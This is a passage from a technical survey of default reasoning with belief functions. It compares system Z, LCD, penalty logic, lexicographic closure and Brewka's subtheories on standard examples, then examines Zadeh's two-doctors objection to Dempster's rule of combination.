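A situation's rank does not depend on how many rules it breaks within a layer. If we add "birds have legs" to the first layer, an ordinary penguin has rank 1 because it does not fly. A penguin without legs breaks two first-layer rules, but its rank is also 1. System Z therefore yields no conclusion about whether penguins have legs, or about any other property they would have inherited from birds if they were not exceptional in one respect.

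### Three ways to use infinitesimal masses

For Benferhat and colleagues, a belief function satisfies the default "A's are B's" if the belief in B given A approaches 1 as the infinitesimals approach 0. By the definition of conditional belief,

bel(B | A) = 1 − pl(A and not B) / pl(A).

This approaches 1 exactly when the ratio of pl(A and not B) to pl(A and B) approaches 0. We then say that "A and B" is infinitely more plausible than "A and not B", and write pl(A and B) ≫ pl(A and not B).

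Many belief functions satisfy a given set of defaults, and the conclusions depend on which of them we use. The most cautious choice is to accept only conclusions that hold in all of them. Benferhat and colleagues prove that this gives the same conclusions as system P. Adams's probability distributions are among these belief functions, so considering the others cannot add conclusions. It does not remove any either, because each belief function orders situations by plausibility, and any such ordering satisfies the rules of system P.

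A bolder choice uses the least-commitment principle, which favours the belief function that leaves every proposition as plausible as the information allows. For the penguin, the procedure first puts 1 − ε₁ on the set of situations in which all three rules hold and ε₁ on the whole frame. This satisfies "birds fly" but neither of the penguin rules. It then moves most of the ε₁ to the set in which the two penguin rules hold, leaving a much smaller ε₂ on the frame. A flightless penguin then has plausibility ε₁ and a flying one ε₂, so the belief function satisfies all three rules.

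This construction always reproduces the layers of system Z, and therefore its conclusions. Like system Z, it does not imply that penguins have legs. The sets that carry mass are nested, and the plausibility of a situation depends only on which of them it falls outside. A flightless penguin is already outside the innermost set, where every rule holds, so removing its legs makes it no less plausible.

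### Deriving the order of the doubts

The third choice is LCD, short for least commitment plus Dempster's rule. Each default gets its own simple support function, which puts almost all the mass on the if-then sentence and an infinitesimal doubt on the whole frame. Dempster's rule combines these functions. This is the same as the naive encoding of the penguin example, except that the doubts must make every default in the list hold in the combined result.

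Let ε₁ be the doubt about "birds fly", ε₂ the doubt about "penguins don't fly" and ε₃ the doubt about "penguins are birds". Each rule's support function gives a situation plausibility 1 if the situation obeys the rule, and a plausibility equal to the rule's doubt if it breaks the rule. Combining the functions multiplies these plausibilities, so a situation's plausibility is the product of the doubts for all the rules it breaks.

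| If Tweety is a penguin and also | Broken rules | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| a bird that flies | penguins don't fly | ε₂ |
| a bird that doesn't fly | birds fly | ε₁ |
| a non-bird that flies | both penguin rules | ε₂ε₃ |
| a non-bird that doesn't fly | penguins are birds | ε₃ |

A proposition is about as plausible as the most plausible situation in which it is true. The requirement that all three defaults hold therefore becomes:

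- for "birds fly", 1 ≫ ε₁
- for "penguins don't fly", the larger of ε₁ and ε₃ ≫ ε₂
- for "penguins are birds", the larger of ε₁ and ε₂ ≫ ε₃

If ε₂ is at least as large as ε₃, then ε₃ cannot meet the second condition, so ε₁ must be infinitely larger than ε₂. If ε₃ is the larger of the two, the third condition forces ε₁ to be infinitely larger than ε₃. Either way, ε₁ exceeds both. Least commitment then makes each doubt as large as possible, and because no condition separates ε₂ from ε₃, they come out equal:

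ε₁ ≫ ε₂ = ε₃.

Given that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, not flying has plausibility ε₁ and flying has the smaller plausibility ε₂, so the system concludes that Tweety does not fly. It does this without being given the information that penguins are a special case. The order of ε₁ and ε₂ follows from the requirement that "penguins don't fly" hold for penguins, which it could not if the bird rule were equally strong.

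Ordinary numbers in place of infinitesimals give results close to the limit. The belief that Tweety does not fly is 0.990 with doubts of 0.1 for the bird rule and 0.001 for the penguin rule, and 0.999 with doubts of 0.01 and 0.00001. Deutsch-McLeish had already tried setting the penguin rule's doubt to the square of the bird rule's. LCD reaches a similar order without any information about how common flying penguins or flightless birds are.

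The method seems inconsistent with Smets's earlier defence of Dempster's rule. Smets and Hsia had objected to the naive encoding because it combined two rules that were not distinct evidence. Here Smets and his co-authors combine the same two rules, justifying this by assuming that each default comes from a distinct source. The choice of weights now reflects the dependence between the rules, since the doubt about the penguin rule depends on which other rules are in the list.

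### Why the division does not matter

Although the transferable belief model allows mass on the empty set, Benferhat and colleagues assume normalised belief functions. They explain in a footnote that they study only ratios, which normalisation does not change, so Dempster's rule and the unnormalised rule give the same defaults.

Combining the defaults produces no conflict. In the penguin example, an ordinary flying bird obeys all three rules, so it belongs to every set that we intersect, and no intersection is empty. Any consistent set of defaults has some situation that obeys every rule in this way. Conflict arises only when we learn that Tweety is a penguin, which had a plausibility of ε₁. Conditioning on this moves nearly all the mass, 1 − ε₁, to the empty set.

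The footnote is therefore correct because the paper defines a default by a ratio test, which already includes the division. The unnormalised belief in "doesn't fly" is about ε₁, so it approaches 0 rather than 1, as it did in Smets and Hsia's first network.

### Red birds, legs and metal wings

LCD handles red birds the same way system Z does. No rule mentions colour, so a red bird that flies has plausibility 1 and one that doesn't has ε₁. LCD also allows contraposition, because each rule is an if-then sentence. Something that doesn't fly is presumably not a bird, since a flightless bird has plausibility ε₁ and a flightless non-bird has plausibility 1. Lehmann's *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* supports this use of defaults.

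For the legs, let ε₄ be the doubt about "birds have legs". This rule conflicts with none of the others, so ε₄ equals ε₁. A penguin with legs has a plausibility of ε₁, because in the most plausible case it only fails to fly. A penguin without legs is either a flightless bird that also breaks the legs rule, with ε₁ε₄, or not a bird at all, with ε₃. Both are infinitely smaller than ε₁, so penguins have legs. (The paper's formula for the legs rule mentions penguins where it should mention birds, and this makes it miss the ε₃. The conclusion is the same.)

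Multiplication makes the difference here, because a second broken rule adds a second small factor. Goldszmidt and Pearl's Z⁺ had extended system Z to rules of different strengths, but it still ranked each situation by its worst violation. Suppose we add legless birds. We want to conclude that penguins have legs and that legless birds fly. Z⁺ can give either conclusion, depending on the strengths of the rules, but not both, while LCD gives both.

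The case of a penguin with metal wings is less clear. The new rule is "objects with metal wings fly", with doubt ε₅. It conflicts with nothing in ordinary cases, so ε₅ also equals ε₁. If the metal-winged penguin flies, it breaks only the penguin rule, so the plausibility of its flying is ε₂. If it doesn't fly, it breaks both the bird rule and the metal-wing rule, so the plausibility of its not flying is ε₁ε₅. The conditions do not determine which is larger, so LCD draws no conclusion. System Z concludes that the animal does not fly, only because the metal-wing rule is in the first layer. Benferhat and colleagues call this result arbitrary.

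Staying undecided about whether the penguin flies seems right, but it does not quite follow from the paper's principles. Suppose ε₁ and ε₅ are both 0.01, so their product is 0.0001. Flying is then ten times as plausible as not flying if ε₂ is 0.001, but a hundred times less plausible if ε₂ is 0.000001. Both values fit the order that LCD requires if ε₂ shrinks towards 0 as ε₁ to the power 1.5 in the first case and as ε₁ cubed in the second. But under the least commitment principle, every doubt should be as large as possible, which favours the first choice and so implies that the penguin flies. To get the undecided answer, we have to use the principle only to set doubts equal and ignore it when one doubt must be smaller than another.

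The same openness affects the paper's lemma that all the belief functions in LCD's family order the situations the same way. The two choices of ε₂ just given order the metal-winged penguins in opposite ways, so the lemma can hold only if we treat the infinitesimals as variables and fix nothing about them except the derived order.

### Repeated rules and independent reasons

In the original Nixon example, the two doubts are equal and LCD draws no conclusion. It can still conclude something that both sides of a conflict support. The 1988 paper *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (Neufeld and Poole, 2013) uses a version in which Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, nobody is both, and doves and hawks are all political. We would like to conclude that Nixon is political without deciding whether he is a dove or a hawk. In LCD, he need break only one rule if he is political but at least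 two if he is not, which is infinitely less plausible. LCD therefore concludes that he is political, while "hawk" and "dove" remain tied.

Not every later system can do this. Giordano and Gliozzi describe someone who is both Italian and German. Italians normally have a residence in Italy and Germans in Germany, and in the example nobody has both. Relevant Closure removes both defaults because both are involved in the conflict, so it cannot conclude that the person has a residence anywhere. LCD would still conclude that the person has a residence, for the same reason that it keeps "political".

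Suppose someone accidentally enters the Quaker rule twice. With finite weights of 0.9, the two copies combine to 0.99, and Dempster's rule gives 0.908 for "pacifist" and 0.083 against, so the duplicate breaks the tie. In LCD, a Quaker who is not a pacifist breaks both copies, so the default requires only that the product ε₁ε₂ be infinitesimal. The Republican rule requires that ε₃ be infinitesimal. Least commitment sets the product equal to ε₃, which preserves the tie. For example, if ε₃ is one in a million, each copy might have a doubt of one in a thousand, and the two together would count as one rule.

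Other methods count each copy of a rule. Lang's *Syntax-based default reasoning as probabilistic model-based diagnosis* treats each rule as the report of a source that fails independently with the same tiny probability. When the reports conflict, the most probable explanation is the one with the fewest failed sources. One report for a statement and one against it give a tie, and a second report against it means the statement is rejected. Counting the second report is correct if two people independently told us about Quakers, but not if one person's remark was entered in the database twice. LCD always assumes that identical rules are the same remark entered twice.

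Suppose we add the rule "ecologists are pacifists" and learn that Nixon was also an ecologist. The three rules have separate premises, so each rule's doubt only has to be infinitesimal, and LCD makes all three doubts equal. If Nixon is a pacifist, he breaks only the Republican rule, which has plausibility ε₃. If he is not, he breaks both the Quaker and ecologist rules, which has plausibility ε₁ε₂ and is infinitely smaller. LCD's belief that he is a pacifist therefore approaches 1.

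As the weights of the rules approach 1, adding the ecologist rule turns a perfect tie into near certainty that Nixon is a pacifist. Benferhat and colleagues admit that this may be disappointing, and trace it to the assumption of independent sources. Two independent reasons are better than one, but the size of the effect is hard to defend. With weights of 0.9, the ecologist rule raises the belief in "pacifist" from 0.474 to 0.908, which leaves some belief in the opposite conclusion. The two reasons may also not be independent, since the same people may have become both Quakers and ecologists because they dislike violence.

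Counting reasons also makes the answer depend on how we divide up the rules. An example from Giordano and Gliozzi has three rules: students don't pay taxes, students are young, and employees are not young and do pay taxes. An employed student who is young and pays no taxes breaks one rule, while one who is not young and pays taxes breaks two, so LCD implies that employed students are young and pay no taxes. But if we write the first two rules as one, "students are young and don't pay taxes", each kind of employed student breaks one rule and LCD favors neither conclusion. The paper's claim that LCD does not depend on syntax therefore holds for repeated rules but not for merged or split ones.

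### Related systems

LCD derives its doubts from the requirement that every default hold. We can instead fix the doubts in advance using the layers of system Z, and Benferhat and colleagues show that three ways of doing so reproduce three existing systems.

With the first choice, every rule in layer i gets the doubt εⁱ. A situation that breaks two first-layer rules and one second-layer rule has plausibility ε × ε × ε² = ε⁴. The exponents add, and the preferred situation is the one with the smallest total. This is penalty logic, which Gadi Pinkas introduced in 1991. Because penalties add, breaking several general rules can carry a larger penalty than breaking one specific rule.

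The connection also holds for ordinary numbers. In *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex turn a penalty of *a* into a simple support function of weight 1 − e⁻ᵃ. When these functions are combined without normalization, the total penalty of a situation is minus the logarithm of its plausibility. If the Quaker rule has a weight of 0.9 and the Republican rule 0.95, their penalties are 2.30 and 3.00. A pacifist Nixon violates the Republican rule and a non-pacifist Nixon violates the Quaker rule, so penalty logic concludes that he is not a pacifist. The size of the difference doesn't affect this conclusion, whereas Dempster's rule still gives a belief of 0.31 to the claim that he is a pacifist.

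The second choice gives all the rules in a layer the same doubt and makes the doubt in each higher layer infinitely smaller than the product of all the doubts below it. No number of general rules can then outweigh one specific rule. Within a layer, the situation that breaks fewer rules wins. This is the lexicographic approach, which Lehmann and several other researchers had developed. The third choice keeps the separation between layers but leaves the doubts within a layer incomparable. Within a layer, one situation beats another only if the rules it breaks are a proper subset of those the other breaks. This gives Gerhard Brewka's preferred subtheories.

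We can compute what each system concludes in the examples so far. A dash means that it draws no conclusion.

| Example | P | Z | LCD | Penalty | Lexicographic | Brewka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin and bird | doesn't fly | doesn't fly | doesn't fly | doesn't fly | doesn't fly | doesn't fly |
| Red bird | – | flies | flies | flies | flies | flies |
| Penguin's legs | – | – | has legs | has legs | has legs | has legs |
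| Metal-winged penguin | – | doesn't fly | – | – | doesn't fly | doesn't fly |
| Nixon | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Nixon, Quaker rule twice | – | – | – | pacifist | pacifist | – |
| Nixon as an ecologist | – | – | pacifist | pacifist | pacifist | – |

Brewka's system does about as well as LCD by the standards that Benferhat and colleagues set. It gets the metal wings example wrong, and LCD gets the ecologist example wrong. Which mistake is worse depends on whether we think a specific rule should outweigh any combination of general ones.

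The paper proves that LCD yields every conclusion of system P and some others. It also proves that LCD and system Z are incomparable, meaning that each gives conclusions the other doesn't, as the examples of the legs and the metal wings show. LCD is also incomparable with the other three systems. In the table, LCD never reaches a conclusion that penalty logic and the lexicographic approach both miss, but such a case is easy to construct. If we enter the Republican rule twice in the ecologist example, those two systems count two rules on each side and find a tie. LCD treats the copies as one rule and still concludes that Nixon is a pacifist.

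A longer treatment by Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets (2000) extends the common framework to possibilistic logic and to Geffner's conditional entailment. In 2019, Giordano and Gliozzi found LCD incomparable with their own method, MP-closure. MP-closure compares broken rules by inclusion, as Brewka's method does, so the last column of the table applies to it as well. Giordano and Gliozzi prefer inclusion to counting because, when two classes have opposite properties, the lexicographic approach can favour either one depending on how the rules are written.

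Benferhat and colleagues report that LCD also lacks rational monotonicity. This property requires that if A's are generally C's, and we have no default conclusion that A's are not B's, then things that are both A and B are generally C's. New information should not remove a conclusion unless we had expected that information to be false. *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* confirms that the lexicographic approach has this property.

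They give no example, but the metal-winged penguin is one. LCD concludes that it has legs, since a lack of legs adds a factor of ε₄ whether or not it flies. Suppose we then learn that it either flies and has legs or does neither, which LCD had not ruled out. Two situations remain, one with plausibility ε₂ and the other with ε₁ε₄ε₅. Nothing determines which is larger, so LCD no longer concludes that the penguin has legs. That does not seem a serious fault here, because the new information ties having legs to flying, the one question on which LCD was already undecided.

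### What infinitesimal doubts leave out

LCD derives the doubts from the rules, so the question of where the numbers came from does not arise. But as it stands, LCD cannot express knowledge about the strength of the rules, such as the belief that Quakers are much more reliably pacifist than Republicans are non-pacifist. Bourne allows for such knowledge by attaching a strength to each default and using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution that assumes least beyond the given constraints. The lexicographic approach matches a special case of this method.

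Neufeld and Poole object to the infinitesimal reading itself. In general, nobody can find probabilities infinitely close to 1 in the world, so no observation could confirm a default in Adams's sense. The reading also requires exceptional subclasses to be negligibly small. If nearly all birds fly, nearly all emus don't and nearly all emus are birds, then the probability that a bird is an emu must be close to 0. They give the further example of an Australian animal that must be an emu, a kangaroo, a platypus or a dingo. The first three are each exceptional in some way, so under this reading each has a probability close to 0, and the animal is almost certainly a dingo.

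LCD has the same consequence. The emu, the kangaroo and the platypus each break at least one rule and so have infinitesimal plausibility, while the dingo breaks none. The belief that an unknown object is not a penguin approaches 1 in LCD, compared with 0.9 in Smets and Hsia's first network.

Neufeld and Poole prefer to read "birds fly" as a claim that learning something is a bird makes it more likely that it flies. The claim holds even in spring, when most birds may be flightless nestlings. This reading also allows for emus, since learning that an animal is a bird makes it more likely to be an emu. The drawback is that the system never accepts a conclusion. It can show that flying has become more likely, but not whether it is likely enough to act on.

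The vanishing subclasses cause trouble when the evidence is uncertain. LCD draws conclusions only from facts taken as certain. Suppose we extend it to the distant bird that is a penguin with probability 0.6, by adding a simple support function of weight 0.6 for "penguin". The defaults already put almost all the mass on a flying bird that is not a penguin, so almost all of the 0.6 goes to the empty set. After normalization, the belief that the bird flies approaches 1, compared with 0.78 in Smets and Hsia's networks, and the belief that it is a penguin approaches 0. Even a sighting of weight 0.999 makes no difference in the limit, because an ordinary doubt about the sighting is infinitely larger than the doubt about the rule.

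## Zadeh's two doctors and a source that changes nothing

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is Zadeh's example of two doctors diagnosing a patient, which involves no defaults. The patient has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Multiplying each of the first doctor's masses by each of the second's gives four products.

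| | Concussion: 0.99 | Tumour: 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis: 0.99** | empty set: 0.9801 | empty set: 0.0099 |
| **Tumour: 0.01** | empty set: 0.0099 | tumour: 0.0001 |

Only one pair of diagnoses agrees, so κ = 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself and gives the tumour a belief of 1, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million.

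Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who invented fuzzy sets, introduced the example in a 1979 memo. It became widely known through two pieces in *AI Magazine*: his 1984 review of *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* and his article *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986).

The transferable belief model does not avoid the problem. Its unnormalised rule assigns 0.0001 to the tumour and 0.9999 to the empty set, and the large value on the empty set is at least a sign that something is wrong with the evidence. But the pignistic formula divides by 1 − 0.9999, so the betting probability of a tumour is also 1. A user who ignored the sign would bet on the tumour as if it were certain, while believing in it only to degree 0.0001.

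This kind of result can occur without a large conflict. Suppose both doctors give the tumour 0.99, but the first gives the remaining 0.01 to meningitis and the second gives 0.01 to concussion. The conflict is only 0.0199, but the tumour again gets a belief of 1. Both doctors' small doubts disappear because each doctor excludes the other's alternative.

### When Zadeh would allow the rule

Zadeh objected to the division but not to the theory as a whole. In his 1984 review, he called the theory a natural, important and useful extension of probability. In a later exchange, which Clark, Baldwin and colleagues published as *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, he still considered it appropriate for problems whose premises are precisely worded and have probabilities attached, and whose information is coarse only in certain restricted ways. For example, "Mary was born in March"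 is coarse because it gives the month but not the day.

The review explains the division with a story in which a minister of defence asks a group of experts where a foreign submarine is hiding. Some name an area, and the others reply that there is no submarine. Normalising means ignoring the second group. If nine experts out of ten believe there is no submarine and the tenth places it in the northern bay, normalising raises the support for the bay from 0.1 to 1. Zadeh complained that this "suppresses an important aspect of the experts opinion".

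The minister could fix this by adding "no submarine" to the frame, where it would get 0.9. This does not help with the doctors. If we add "some other disease" to their frame without changing their masses, both doctors exclude it, so the tumour still gets a belief of 1.

In the 1986 article, Zadeh rebuilt the theory from database tables. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, reproduces one that gives an age range for each of five employees. The mass of a range is the fraction of employees with that range. Two of the five are certainly under 25 and one more may be, so "under 25" has a belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.6.

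A second source of evidence adds a second column. In their 1986 paper *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) argue that two sources are combinable only if some table could hold both columns with overlapping entries in every row. The doctors fail this test because the first doctor's column has "meningitis" in 99 rows out of 100, and nothing in the second doctor's column overlaps with it.

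Zadeh's condition would forbid Dempster's rule in many more cases than that of the doctors, including most of the conflicts where people who reason with defaults want to use it. In a second example from Zadeh and Ralescu, one source puts 2/3 on one possibility and 1/3 on another, and the other source reverses the two numbers. Each possibility appears in both columns, but at least a third of the rows must clash. By the same reasoning, two probability distributions pass only if they are identical, and two opposed simple support functions pass only if their weights add up to 1 or less. Shafer's friends Betty and Sally, with weights of 0.9 each, therefore fail when they disagree about the tree limb. The bird rule and the penguin rule also fail once we know that Tweety is a penguin.

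Passing the test does not make Dempster's answer correct either. Suppose one source supports "red" with weight 0.4 and another supports "not red" with weight 0.4. In a table without clashes, 40 rows out of 100 support "red", 40 support "not red" and 20 support neither, so belief in "red" is 0.4. Dempster's rule gives 0.286 because it pairs the entries as if at random and then discards the pairs that clash.

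### Two surveys or two symptoms

In the 1985 paper *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Lemmer (2013) shows the same mismatch with an urn of balls. Each ball has a true label of a, b or c. Balls labelled a are light and the others are heavy. Balls labelled a or b are red, and those labelled c are blue. One sensor measures weight and the other detects colour, and neither makes mistakes.

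Suppose the urn holds equal numbers of each kind. The weight sensor puts 1/3 on a and 2/3 on {b, c}, and the colour sensor puts 2/3 on {a, b} and 1/3 on c. Dempster's rule gives a conflict of 1/9, from balls that are both light and blue, although the urn contains none. Dividing by the remaining 8/9 gives 1/4 to a, 1/2 to b and 1/4 to c, whereas the true fraction of each is 1/3.

Lemmer concludes that sensors which never err cannot be independent, except in trivial cases. If they were, they would sometimes contradict each other, and then at least one would be wrong. Matching the two readings ball by ball, instead of multiplying the totals, would recover the true fractions without conflict. Dezert, Tchamova and Dambreville (2011), in *On the mathematical theory of evidence and Dempster's rule of combination*, also find that the conflict disappears when they combine the sources consistently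 with probability theory.

Lemmer also describes a population for which Dempster's rule is correct. We start with blank balls and let each sensor label them at random, in the proportions given by its masses. We throw away every ball with contradictory labels, and only then choose each remaining ball's true label from the overlap. If we do this with 10,000 patients and Zadeh's two doctors, we expect to throw away all but one patient, who has a tumour.

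This makes the rule look useless for real patients, who have their diseases before any doctor sees them. But Zadeh's tables and Lemmer's first urn both treat the masses as two surveys of one population, while Yen treats them as conditional on different pieces of evidence. In one of his examples, the first mass function describes the ages of employees in the accounting department and the second the ages of employees in California. The two can differ without contradiction because they cover different groups, and combining them should tell us about accountants in California.

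Yen proves that on this reading a consistent table exists whenever at least one set from one source overlaps at least one set from the other. Dempster's rule gives a result under exactly the same condition. Yen's construction gives a table of 199 patients for the two doctors.

| Patients | What the doctors find | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | only the first doctor's symptoms | meningitis |
| 99 | only the second doctor's symptoms | concussion |
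| 1 | both sets of symptoms | tumour |

Of the 100 patients with the symptoms the first doctor found, 99 have meningitis and one has a tumour. Of the 100 with the symptoms the second doctor found, 99 have concussion and one has a tumour. Both doctors are therefore accurate about what their own findings imply. Every patient with both sets of symptoms has a tumour, so the answer that Zadeh found absurd is correct in this case.

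Yen acknowledges that in general many tables fit the same two mass functions, so we need further assumptions, such as conditional independence, to choose among them. The doctors' case needs no such assumptions, because nobody with the symptoms the first doctor observed has concussion and nobody with those the second observed has meningitis, so a patient with both sets of symptoms can only have a tumour.

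### The same verdict from Bayes's theorem

Suppose we read the doctors' figures as likelihoods, so that the first doctor's findings are 99 times as probable under meningitis as under a tumour and impossible under concussion. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes's theorem multiplies the likelihoods for each condition:

- meningitis: 0.99 × 0 = 0
- concussion: 0 × 0.99 = 0
- tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

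Dividing by the total gives the tumour a probability of 1. Unequal priors change nothing, as long as the tumour's prior is above 0.

This agreement is expected because Bayesian conditioning is a special case of Dempster's rule, as Shafer describes in his 2016 memoir. Critics had complained that Dempster's rule relies on an intuitive judgement that the evidence is independent, while probability theory has a definition of independence. Shafer replied that a Bayesian must also judge whether that definition fits the evidence, because this cannot be determined mathematically. On this view, anyone who finds the tumour diagnosis absurd should question the doctors' figures, since rejecting Dempster's rule would mean rejecting Bayes's theorem too.

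Dezert, Tchamova and Han object in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example* that the two rules disagree whenever the prior probabilities are informative. This is correct if the doctors' figures already include the prior. Suppose that 1 per cent of such patients have a tumour and the rest divide equally between the other two conditions. Taking this into account, each doctor gives 0.98 to the favoured diagnosis, 0.01 to the other doctor's and 0.01 to a tumour. Dempster's rule then gives the tumour 0.005. But a figure of 0.01 for a condition that affects 1 per cent of patients is no evidence against it. If we multiply the doctors' figures for each condition, divide by its prior so that the prior counts only once, and normalise, the probability of a tumour is 0.20.

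Dempster's rule went wrong here because the two opinions both relied on the rarity of tumours, so they were not distinct evidence. If we enter the prior once, as a separate mass function, and use the doctors' findings as likelihoods, the rule also gives 0.20. The objection is a useful warning about where the figures come from, but it does not affect Zadeh's original example, where the zeros in the doctors' figures give the tumour a probability of 1 whether the prior is counted once or twice.

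### What the zeros do

The first doctor gives no mass to concussion or to any set that includes it, which amounts to claiming that concussion is impossible. The second doctor makes the same claim about meningitis. If both claims are true, the tumour is the only possibility left, however unlikely it seemed at first.

To test how much depends on the zeros, we can let each doctor give a small mass ε to the other's diagnosis and take it from the favoured one. The tumour keeps its 0.01 from each, and its belief after Dempster's rule is

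0.0001 / (0.0001 + 2ε(0.99 − ε)).

| Mass on the other doctor's diagnosis | Belief in a tumour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |

At ε = 0.01, meningitis and concussion each have a belief of 0.497, which is what most people would expect from two doctors who disagree. Belief in a tumour falls to one half when ε is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A doctor who wrote 0 for concussion probably did not mean to distinguish 0 from one in 20,000, but the combined beliefs depend on that difference.

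This is a practical fault, even though the arithmetic is correct. Bayes's theorem shares it, since using the figures as likelihoods with equal priors would give the same table. The standard precaution with probabilities is never to give probability 0 to anything that could happen. The precaution is easier to forget with a mass function, because leaving a set off the list looks like having no opinion about it. To express no opinion about concussion, a doctor has to put mass on a set that includes it.

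Shafer gives two standard examples of what the numbers in a belief function mean, and each implies a very different treatment of the doctors. One is the partly reliable witness, like Betty or Sally. If the doctors are such witnesses, each doctor's remaining 0.01 belongs on the whole frame, not on the tumour, and Dempster's rule gives 0.497 to meningitis, 0.497 to concussion and 0.005 to the frame. The tumour then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.005.

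Shafer's other example, a generalisation of the witness, is the randomly coded message. A sender picks a code at random from a list and uses it to encode a true message. We know the list and the chance of each code, but not which one the sender picked, so we decode the message with every code. Suppose one message decodes to "meningitis" with probability 0.99 and to "tumour" with probability 0.01, and a second decodes to "concussion" or "tumour" with the same probabilities. Both messages are true, which is possible only if the codes actually used give "tumour" both times. Zadeh's masses fit the coded-message example. Readers who find the answer absurd are probably thinking of the witness example, since they picture doctors who may be mistaken.

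Rolf Haenni defended the rule along similar lines in 2005. According to *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* (Boivin, 2022), Haenni showed that the surprising result came more from how Zadeh had modelled the situation than from a failure of Dempster's rule. Boivin supports this with a small network of belief functions, which Dempster's rule combines into a realistic answer, with a plausibility of 0.99 each for meningitis and concussion and about 0.02 for the tumour. Boivin puts the odds of "meningitis or concussion" against a tumour at 50 to 1.

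The network gives the same answer as the disjunctive rule, which Smets and Hsia used for a bird that might or might not be a penguin. It therefore assumes only that at least one of the doctors is right. This suits two doctors who contradict each other, but when they agree, the second opinion can make us less confident, which it should not. If both give meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01, the disjunctive rule lowers the belief in meningitis to 0.98, whereas Dempster's rule raises it to 0.9999.

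Discounting keeps Dempster's rule and changes the inputs. If we discount both doctors by 10 per cent, each puts 0.891 on the favoured diagnosis, 0.009 on the tumour and 0.1 on the frame. The combination gives 0.469 to meningitis, 0.469 to concussion, 0.010 to the tumour and 0.053 to the frame. Even a discount of 1 per cent reduces the belief in a tumour to 0.015. Every real doctor is fallible enough to justify a discount of 1 per cent, so discounting is probably the best reply to Zadeh's example as a medical problem.

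The user has to choose the discount, and the choice matters most when the discount is very small. With a discount of one in 10,000, the tumour still has a belief of 0.34. The user should also choose the discount before seeing the reports, because discounting only after an unwelcome answer is a different rule, in which the conflict itself counts as evidence against the doctors.

### An electrical test

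Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter by experiment. They designed a circuit with a 6-volt battery and three lights, one for each condition, and used 0.9 and 0.1 in place of Zadeh's 0.99 and 0.01. The first half sends 32.5 milliamps through light A, none through B and 3.6 through C. The second half sends none through A, 32.5 through B and 3.6 through C. Each half divides its current among the lights in the same proportions as one doctor's masses.

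A circuit simulation with both halves switched on showed 32.5 milliamps through A, 32.5 through B and 6.9 through C, or about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 of the total. Dempster's rule gives all the belief to C. The three researchers concluded that the rule does not match the way nature combines the two sources, and that the experiment supports Zadeh's intuition.

The experiment shows that the currents from two circuits connected in parallel add up. Adding them and dividing by the total averages the two sources, so the design fixed the outcome in advance. A different device would confirm Dempster's rule just as well. If two machines each draw a letter at random, one using each doctor's probabilities, and we record only the draws on which they match, every recorded letter is C.

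The two sources in the circuit also aren't evidence about a single unknown fact. Light A is brightest when only the first half is on, B is brightest when only the second half is on, and the two tie when both halves are on. These are correct descriptions of the circuit in three different states, whereas the doctors are describing one patient with one disease.

### A source that changes nothing

*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Tchamova and Dezert, 2012) gives an example that does not depend on the amount of conflict. The three conditions are A, B and C. The first doctor assigns mass a to A and 1 − a to {A, B}. The second assigns b₁ to {A, B}, b₂ to the whole frame and 1 − b₁ − b₂ to C. Both doctors report something definite, and the example assumes that they are independent and equally reliable.

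Suppose a = 0.7, and the second doctor strongly suspects C, with a mass of 0.8. The other two masses are 0.1 each.

| | {A, B}: 0.1 | C: 0.8 | Whole frame: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 0.7** | A: 0.07 | empty set: 0.56 | A: 0.07 |
| **{A, B}: 0.3** | {A, B}: 0.03 | empty set: 0.24 | {A, B}: 0.03 |

The conflict is 0.8, which leaves 0.14 on A and 0.06 on {A, B}. Dividing each by their sum, 0.2, gives 0.7 and 0.3. These are the first doctor's masses, so the second opinion has had no effect.

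The same cancellation happens for any values. Both of the first doctor's sets lie inside {A, B}, so intersecting them with {A, B} or with the whole frame leaves them as they were, and intersecting them with C gives the empty set. Before the division,

m∩(A) = a(b₁ + b₂)

m∩({A, B}) = (1 − a)(b₁ + b₂)

κ = 1 − b₁ − b₂.

Dempster's rule divides by 1 − κ, which equals b₁ + b₂, and so restores a and 1 − a. The result is the same whether the conflict is 0.01 or 0.99.

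Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of the first source. They consider it worse than Zadeh's example because extreme conflict can't explain it. They argue that if the two sources are equally reliable, both opinions should influence the result.

They also consider an obvious defence, which they call the devil's advocate's. The first doctor has excluded C. If we trust that, we can delete C from the frame, and the second doctor's masses become b₁ + b₂ on {A, B} and 1 − b₁ − b₂ on the empty set. Normalisation then puts all of that doctor's mass on {A, B}, which is now the whole frame. The second doctor had no view on A versus B, and so has nothing to contribute once C is gone.

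Tchamova and Dezert reject the defence as fallacious because it treats the first doctor's exclusion of C as an absolute truth and then adjusts the second doctor's opinion to fit. They argue that the exclusion reflects only the first doctor's partial knowledge, so other evidence should be able to overturn it.

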